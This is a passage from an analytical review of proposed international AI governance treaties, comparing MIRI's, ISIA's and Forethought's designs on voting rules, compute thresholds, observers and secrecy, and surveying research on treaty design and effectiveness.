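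The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that stop training frontier models would split 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. China could join as an investor but not as a founder.

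The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

Companies could buy equity but could not vote, and the proposal does not discuss how this affects the balance of votes. If every share voted, the United States and all its co-founders would together have 67 per cent, only just enough for a major decision. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would have 67.5 per cent of those, enough to reach two thirds alone. The founders' separate agreement would then be the only check left, but the draft treaty text at the end of the proposal leaves it out. Forethought calls the piece work in progress, so the omission may be an oversight, but it would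 matter a great deal in a real treaty.

The proposal also gives the other founders a physical check on the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be on American soil. Where technically possible, the project would encrypt its models and split them among the founders, so that two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock a model. A government that distrusted the voting rules might value these safeguards more than its votes.

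Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. The treaty text does not describe observers or a secretariat. The project would contract out AI development to one or more companies.

Forethought's survey describes a voting rule from the original Intelsat that its proposal does not use. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent, and European support was no longer needed. The Europeans could therefore delay a decision and bargain over it, but not block it permanently.

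### Framework conventions and summits

Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention, in which states first accept general duties and then add details in later protocols, as they did on climate and conventional weapons. The two scholars acknowledge that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and they recommend a hybrid with a wide scope but specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree.

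A framework convention can have almost any procedure. The drafters could write the voting thresholds into it, as the High Seas Treaty's drafters did, or leave them to the first conference and risk a deadlock like the one over voting rules in the climate talks since 1995. They would have the same choice for the rules on observers and the powers of the staff. A state could also join the convention without joining a protocol on training limits.

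Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) propose a less formal design in their memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. Governments have held AI summits since 2023, which have produced declarations and voluntary promises by companies. The memo's authors recommend splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the most advanced AI and admit governments by criteria such as national AI capabilities. They suggest 16 members for this track, including the United States, China, India and the EU. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public and would be open to many more countries.

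The leading AI companies would join Track 1, as observers if only states could be members. Of these designs, only this one gives companies a regular seat. The argument for including them is that they build the systems under discussion and made commitments at earlier summits. But a company like OpenAI could attend meetings from which most governments were absent. Two of the memo's authors worked for Google DeepMind, which would presumably be admitted.

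The Track 1 members would choose the hosts and set their track's agenda, while each host would keep the final say over what its summit produced. A small team would carry over from one summit to the next, but it would have no power to inspect or regulate anyone.

Some of this is already happening informally. The G7 leaders invited the heads of AI companies to join them at Évian in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings (2026).

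### Lowering the reporting threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for limiting or verifying AI development and finds that only four specify a limit on computation. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 10²² FLOP, while two other proposals would start at 10²⁵, a thousand times higher. With so little agreement, negotiators would probably pick a threshold that they later had to revise, whichever treaty body design they adopted.

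They would also have to revise it because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a run of 10²² FLOP would, in a little over four years, produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does today.

Suppose tests show this happening and the staff want to cut the reporting threshold by two-thirds. The table shows what would happen under each design, with a reporting threshold added to any design that lacks one.

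| Design | Who proposes | Who decides | How long it takes | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Director-General | United States and China, by consensus | immediate for 30 days, then needs approval | either of the two |
| ISIA treaty | Director-General | council of 15, by majority | immediate for 30 days; a vote can follow 24 hours of seeking consensus | eight members, if all vote |
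| Forethought's project | not specified | investing countries, by weighted majority | not specified | the United States alone |
| Framework convention | usually a party | parties to the protocol | about eight months or two years, on the ozone record | depends on the protocol |
| Two-track summit | Track 1 committee | participants, without binding force | until the next summit or interim meeting | anyone, for themselves |

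Under MIRI's agreement, the Director-General could lower the threshold the same day if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it, so inaction by either China or the United States would restore the old threshold. However, the article does not prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31, which could keep the lower threshold in place indefinitely unless somebody vetoed it.

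The draft is less clear about non-urgent changes. Article III has the staff propose them, which suggests that the Council must approve them, but Article XIV lets the staff make them, subject to a veto. A government that stayed silent to avoid taking a position could therefore block a change under Article III but would let it through under Article XIV.

Under the ISIA treaty, no single country could refuse the cut. The quorum is ten members, so if only ten attended and all voted, six votes would be enough, and fewer if some abstained. A majority could impose the cut on both the United States and China. Those two countries would be unlikely to accept that in advance, which may be why MIRI's researchers moved to a council of two. Scher and colleagues write that the voting power in their draft reflects "underlying geopolitical realities".

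The ISIA treaty anticipates that a real treaty would move details such as thresholds into annexes. The conference revises annexes on the Council's recommendation and need only meet once a year, so a decision that would otherwise take a day could take months.

In the project Forethought proposes, changing the threshold is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States alone could lower it or block a reduction. Countries outside the project would have no vote on the new limit but would have to respect it to keep trading in AI products.

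A lower threshold would achieve little if nobody could check compliance. MIRI's agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. At full speed, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the banned level in two years. The staff would therefore already depend on honest reporting from owners of small clusters, and a lower threshold would increase that dependence unless they also cut the permitted cluster size. The Director-General's emergency power covers both the threshold and the cluster size.

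The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would not rely on a numerical threshold. Countries would instead pause AI development when government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. This would let people who test models make the decision, but it raises the question of whose institutes would decide and what would happen if they disagreed. When Velasco and colleagues wrote, the international network of these institutes had members from nine countries and the EU, but not China.

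### Speed, and when to loosen the rules

The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted an adjustment and an amendment at the same meeting in 1990. The adjustment took effect after about eight months and the amendment after about two years. If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell to a third each year, it would fall by about half in eight months and by about nine tenths in two years. If an AI treaty could change its thresholds only by amendment, each new threshold would be far out of date by the time it took effect.

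Scher and colleagues propose banning research into better training methods to slow the improvement itself. If the ban worked, the threshold would seldom need to move. But they expect some progress to continue, and a single discovery can equal years of ordinary progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

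The methods of checking compliance would also change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals rely on technology that is not ready, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. A treaty that specified one method could soon be stuck with a bad one, so the staff would need some freedom to change methods.

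The designs pay less attention to loosening the rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that it is still unclear which conditions should decide when governments relax the limits. MIRI's agreement suggests some conditions, including years of successful alignment research, but leaves the decision to the Council, where either member could keep the limits in place indefinitely. That is reassuring if the danger remains, but a government could also refuse to relax them for commercial or military reasons.

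### Who has to be in the room

MIRI and Forethought would both give most of the power to a few governments, but they choose different ones. In MIRI's proposal, Scher and colleagues put China on the Council from the start because they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Forethought presumes that Washington would refuse China as a founder and instead chooses allies that supply essential chipmaking technology. Both have special arrangements for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. MIRI suggests that Taiwan accept the rules and inspections without becoming a party, as it does with nuclear safeguards, while Forethought would let it join later as an ordinary investor.

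A small council is easier to run but hard to enlarge. Each new member of MIRI's Council would get a veto over everything, including inspections, so the first two members would have good reason to keep others out. Forethought's proposed body could admit investors without giving any of them a veto, but only because the United States would start with a majority.

Some 2026 proposals put more weight on wide membership. The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, argued in a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a coalition of democracies is too narrow. It wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verifying frontier AI, with the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks playing a central role in setting testing and reporting standards. An article from the National University of Singapore instead proposes an international agency that would start with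 willing states, scientists, civil society and companies, because "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis".

In July 2026, AI company employees published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

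### Company experts and secrets

An AI treaty body would need company engineers as much as the ozone panels do, because a few companies hold much of the knowledge of how to train the strongest models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. Their draft mostly treats these researchers as a risk to manage. Governments would interview them, monitor where those who had worked on restricted topics were employed, and place auditors in some organisations. But the treaty body's staff would also have to keep a list of permitted training techniques, and could hardly do so without hiring some of these researchers.

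The draft has no conflict-of-interest rules like those of the ozone panels. Such conflicts would matter in setting the reporting threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would mainly affect the largest developers, while one of 10²² would also affect start-ups and universities. A large company might argue for the higher threshold to avoid the paperwork, or for the lower one to burden its smaller rivals.

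Secrecy is harder to handle because training code is valuable to companies and some data centres do military work. MIRI's agreement would forbid inspectors to remove data from a training site, and governments would not get access to models trained by others without the owner's permission. But the staff would still have to give Washington and Beijing all the information they received. The ISIA treaty would be more protective, since the agency would keep information on a declared run to itself unless the run broke the rules, in which case it would have to give every party enough information to judge the violation.

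Neither text has a rule letting NGOs or independent scientists attend meetings. Outsiders could report violations, and both texts offer whistleblowers asylum abroad and protection from retaliation. These provisions would help someone who had seen a hidden data centre, but not a scientist who thought the threshold was too high.

A treaty could open meetings on general rules to observers and close those on particular sites. Secrecy is a good reason to exclude observers from an inspection or a discussion of one company's code, but a much weaker reason to exclude them from a debate on the threshold, which could rely on published research and summaries of test results. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular, detailed reports even though it must also protect industrial secrets.

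China's new World AI Cooperation Organization had 37 members soon after its launch in July 2026. Its council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The rule as reported does not cover NGOs, universities or companies.

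## What studies of many treaties show

Proposed AI treaty bodies are modelled mostly on famous organisations such as Intelsat and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most organisations are smaller and less studied. Half of those in *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton 2015) had fewer than ten founding members. Famous cases can also mislead, because people write about talks that collapse or succeed spectacularly and rarely about a commission that meets every year and passes its budget. Comparing hundreds of treaties corrects for this, but it is still hard to show that a rule caused a result.

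### How states choose voting rules

Blake and Payton found the voting rules of 266 out of 334 organisations that governments founded between 1944 and 2005. They recorded the rule that each organisation's highest body first had for ordinary policy decisions. Of the 266, 44 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent required unanimity or consensus, and 18 per cent gave some members more votes than others. The founders put off choosing a rule, as those of the climate convention did, in only nine cases.

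Organisations with more founders were much less likely to have a unanimity rule. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, the chance of such a rule was about even with five founders, about a quarter with 15, and close to zero with more than 40. The organisation's subject and the founders' power also affected the chance.

| Type of organisation | Rule it favours | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
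| Bank or fund | weighted voting | 76 points |
| Security | unanimity | 48 points |
| Other economic body | unanimity | 36 points |
| Commodity body, such as OPEC | weighted voting | 30 points |
| Any with a major power among its founders | weighted voting | 8 points |

Governments evidently want a veto when their security is at stake, and a bank gives its largest lenders extra votes because it needs them. An AI safety agreement would deal with security, need the major powers and perhaps invite every state, so the model implies three different voting rules.

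Blake and Payton also recorded only one rule per organisation, but the parties to the ozone treaty, for example, use different procedures to change limits on chemicals already covered and to add new ones. They put consensus and unanimity in one category, although presidents of climate summits have declared consensus despite objections from several states.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, explain the choice of voting rule as a trade-off. Requiring a larger majority makes it harder to decide anything, but means fewer states can be outvoted and exploited. They predict that similar states will accept smaller majorities, as will patient states, which can tolerate losing a vote now if they expect to win later. They find every existing system unsatisfactory. In theory they would prefer quadratic voting, in which a member buys votes at a total price that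 rises with the square of the number bought. Members who care most could have more say, but would pay steeply for it. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual to introduce any time soon.

Druschke (2026) reports that large economies can steer money towards their preferred partners when votes are weighted by financial contributions, but finds no sign of this at the UN. Forethought's proposed AI project would be open to the same problem because it would allocate votes in proportion to investment.

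Blake and Payton found no link between democracy and willingness to accept majority voting. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, found that the mix of democratic and autocratic governments affects the design of general-purpose organisations but not of those with a specific task. That is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty body, which would have a specific task and would need both China and the United States.

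### Clauses, observers and staff

States choose voting rules together with the rest of a treaty. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that those using majority or weighted voting were more likely to have exit clauses than those requiring unanimity. They attribute this to weak states treating the right to leave as insurance against being outvoted.

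In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos looked at individual clauses in a random sample of treaties registered with the UN. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security, and includes agreements between just two states. About half of the treaties have a procedure for settling disputes, ranging from friendly negotiation to compulsory judgment by a court. Fewer than a third of the environmental treaties have one, about half the share among human rights treaties.

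Koremenos concludes that treaty design is "neither random nor uniform". She attributes the differences to the problems states are trying to solve, such as a temptation to cheat or a disagreement over who gains most. If she is right, a clause copied from one treaty may not suit another that addresses a different problem.

Jonas Tallberg and three colleagues coded the formal access rules of 298 bodies in 50 organisations from 1950 to 2010 and found that access for NGOs, companies and other outsiders had grown in every policy field and world region. Organisations opened up more where outsiders had expertise or resources that governments needed and where more members were democracies, and less where governments worried about their sovereignty. Earlier research had overstated the effect of a general belief that outsiders ought to take part, because scholars had tended to study unusually open organisations.

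This fits the cyber talks, where Russia called the admission of NGOs a sovereign decision. It also suggests that AI companies would gain access to a treaty body more easily than campaigners, since governments depend on the companies' knowledge.

The standard comparison of secretariats is *Managers of Global Change* (2009), edited by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, which covers nine international environmental bureaucracies. It found that the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the staff and their leaders explained a secretariat's influence better than its formal powers did. The small ozone secretariat had considerable influence, while governments tightly restricted the larger climate secretariat. None of the nine could inspect military sites, so the finding may not carry over to an organisation like the OPCW.

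*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes delegation, in which governments give tasks to an organisation's staff, from pooling, in which they give up their vetoes over decisions. Governments delegate more but pool less in organisations that cover more subjects. By that pattern, they would more readily accept majority votes in a body that dealt only with training limits than in one that covered all of AI.

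Governments may also be wary of a secretariat with too much expertise. In a formal model by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), staff slant their recommendations to suit powerful states, but greater expertise limits how much they can do this. Expertise therefore makes a large vote share less valuable to the dominant state, and states will join only if the staff's expertise is limited. The model has not been tested on AI, where the staff would start out knowing much less than the companies.

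### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of this question in PNAS in 2022. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty. They then pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security mostly had no measurable effect, and the convention on children's rights was associated with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that outside trade and finance, the only design choice linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies.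 Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not linked to better results.

In the review, treaties also seemed to do less the more countries negotiated them, perhaps because a large conference working by consensus has to weaken the text to accommodate everyone. Effects were largest when states signed, smaller when they ratified and absent when the treaty entered into force. Hoffman's team infers that negotiating and signing change governments' behaviour more than legal obligation does. Nuclear testing has nearly stopped under a treaty that is not yet in force, which fits this inference. But a government may also sign because it has already decided to change.

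There are several reasons to be cautious about the headline result. To combine studies that measured very different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty estimated to cut pollution by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, would score 2.5. One estimated to cut it by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, would score 1.25. The scores therefore indicate how confident researchers can be that there was some effect, but they are a poor guide to how large it was.

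The 224 studies also cover only a small fraction of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. The published research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, framed the project around health, which is an odd starting point for judging arms control. Its examples of enforcement included "naming and shaming", whereas the later brief mentions sanctions and expulsion. How the researchers defined enforcement could affect their widely quoted finding about treaty design.

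Many studies compare a treaty's members with non-members, which can also hide a success. If the landmine ban influenced the United States, which never joined, American restraint would make the treaty look less effective. An average across treaties can hide individual successes too, such as the ozone treaty.

Poirier and Hoffman go too far when they conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. They acknowledge that many treaties have not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit, which does not mean that those treaties have none. Their narrower point about enforcement is more persuasive, because the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members shows how enforcement can work.

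### Rules chosen to suit the problem

States choose a treaty's rules with the problem it addresses in mind, so in all these comparisons a rule can be associated with success without causing it. Better data would not remove this difficulty.

Suppose states solve 80 per cent of easy problems and 20 per cent of hard ones, whatever the voting rule. Suppose also that they choose majority voting for 80 out of 100 easy problems but only 20 out of 100 hard ones, because they want a veto where more is at stake.

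| Rule | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 of 100 |
| Consensus | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 of 100 |

In this example, majority voting appears to double the success rate but actually has no effect. Blake and Payton's results suggest that real choices of voting rule follow a similar pattern, since security organisations lean strongly towards unanimity. The autonomous weapons talks are therefore slow partly because the subject is hard, and not only because they work by consensus. The same difficulty in separating the effect of the voting rule from that of the subject affects the disagreement between Kemp and Vihma over voting in the climate talks.

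The bias could make enforcement look either more or less effective than it is. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. Enforcement will look too effective if governments accept sanctions only where they already expect to comply, and not effective enough if they add sanctions where cheating is most tempting, as Koremenos's theory implies.

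Some researchers have found that human rights improve after countries ratify human rights treaties. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that the researchers did not account for long-term trends that may explain the improvement.

A partial remedy is to compare an organisation with itself before and after a reform. Researchers did this for 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011, using an index that compares the number of decisions each one's main body took in a year with the organisation's own past output. More majority voting went with higher output in the long run. Moving from the lower quarter of organisations to the upper quarter on majority voting raised the index by 0.14. After the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in the European Union in 2009, the model predicted a rise of 0.05, and the actual rise was 0.04, or about 120 more decisions.

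Giving staff more authority was associated with fewer decisions. Opening up to NGOs and companies had no clear effect overall, but its effect depended on the voting rule. Wider access lowered the index by 0.17 where one state could block a decision, and raised it by 0.24 where majority voting was most extensive. The researchers think this is because outsiders' ideas help only if a single government can't veto them.

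This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but reforms do not happen at random either. Governments may extend majority voting when they already agree on more. The effect of voting was also not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. And the index only counts decisions, so a body that passes many empty resolutions would score higher than one that agrees on a single strong treaty. People who work in international organisations see the staff's role differently. In a survey cited by Forethought, they said that independent secretariats make organisations better at solving problems and that consensus rules make them worse.

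### Voting experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can assign the voting rule, which removes the selection problem. In the usual game, one member of a group proposes how to divide a sum of money and the others vote. If the proposal fails, the group tries again, but the delay costs everyone money.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, compared groups of three and seven under majority and unanimity rules. Larger groups took longer to agree, and so did groups that needed unanimity. An earlier experiment suggests that unanimity causes delay only partly because it requires more yes votes, since individuals also rejected more offers when they had a veto. Unanimity did not add more delay in the larger groups than in the smaller ones, contrary to what Miller and Vanberg had expected. Results from groups this small may not carry over to negotiations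 among 190 governments.

Delay can sometimes benefit a group. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022), committees of three divided a budget whose size could change from round to round. Under majority rule, two members may settle too early because each fears being left out of a later deal. Under unanimity, nobody can be left out, so the group can wait for a larger sum. Unanimity was more efficient in the cases where theory predicted it would be, although majority groups shared more equally than expected. Governments that are still learning how dangerous an AI system is could face a similar choice between settling early and waiting, but waiting would carry its own risks.

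These games assume that everyone has already joined. *Voting in International Environmental Agreements* (Dannenberg 2010) let players decide whether to join an agreement to cut pollution, then had the members vote on how much to cut. Many players joined under unanimity and made moderate cuts, while the few who joined under majority voting made very deep ones. Overall welfare did not differ significantly between the two rules. The landmine ban shows the same trade-off, since its supporters got a strict text but China, Russia and the United States did not join. Dannenberg's experiment is probably the most relevant of these to an AI treaty, because states can also refuse to join.

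Researchers have also begun to run such games with AI models as the players. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), the models passed a change in 15 of 24 runs of a conflict scenario under majority rule but in only two under unanimity, and both of those changes benefited everyone. Unanimity protected players from harmful exclusion, but it also let good deals fail. The models played 60 further games under unanimity with two versions of the information on display. In 26 of these games, they passed a change that would benefit everyone with one version but not with the other, and in one game the reverse happened. Because the results depend so much on presentation, they are weak evidence about how diplomats would vote.
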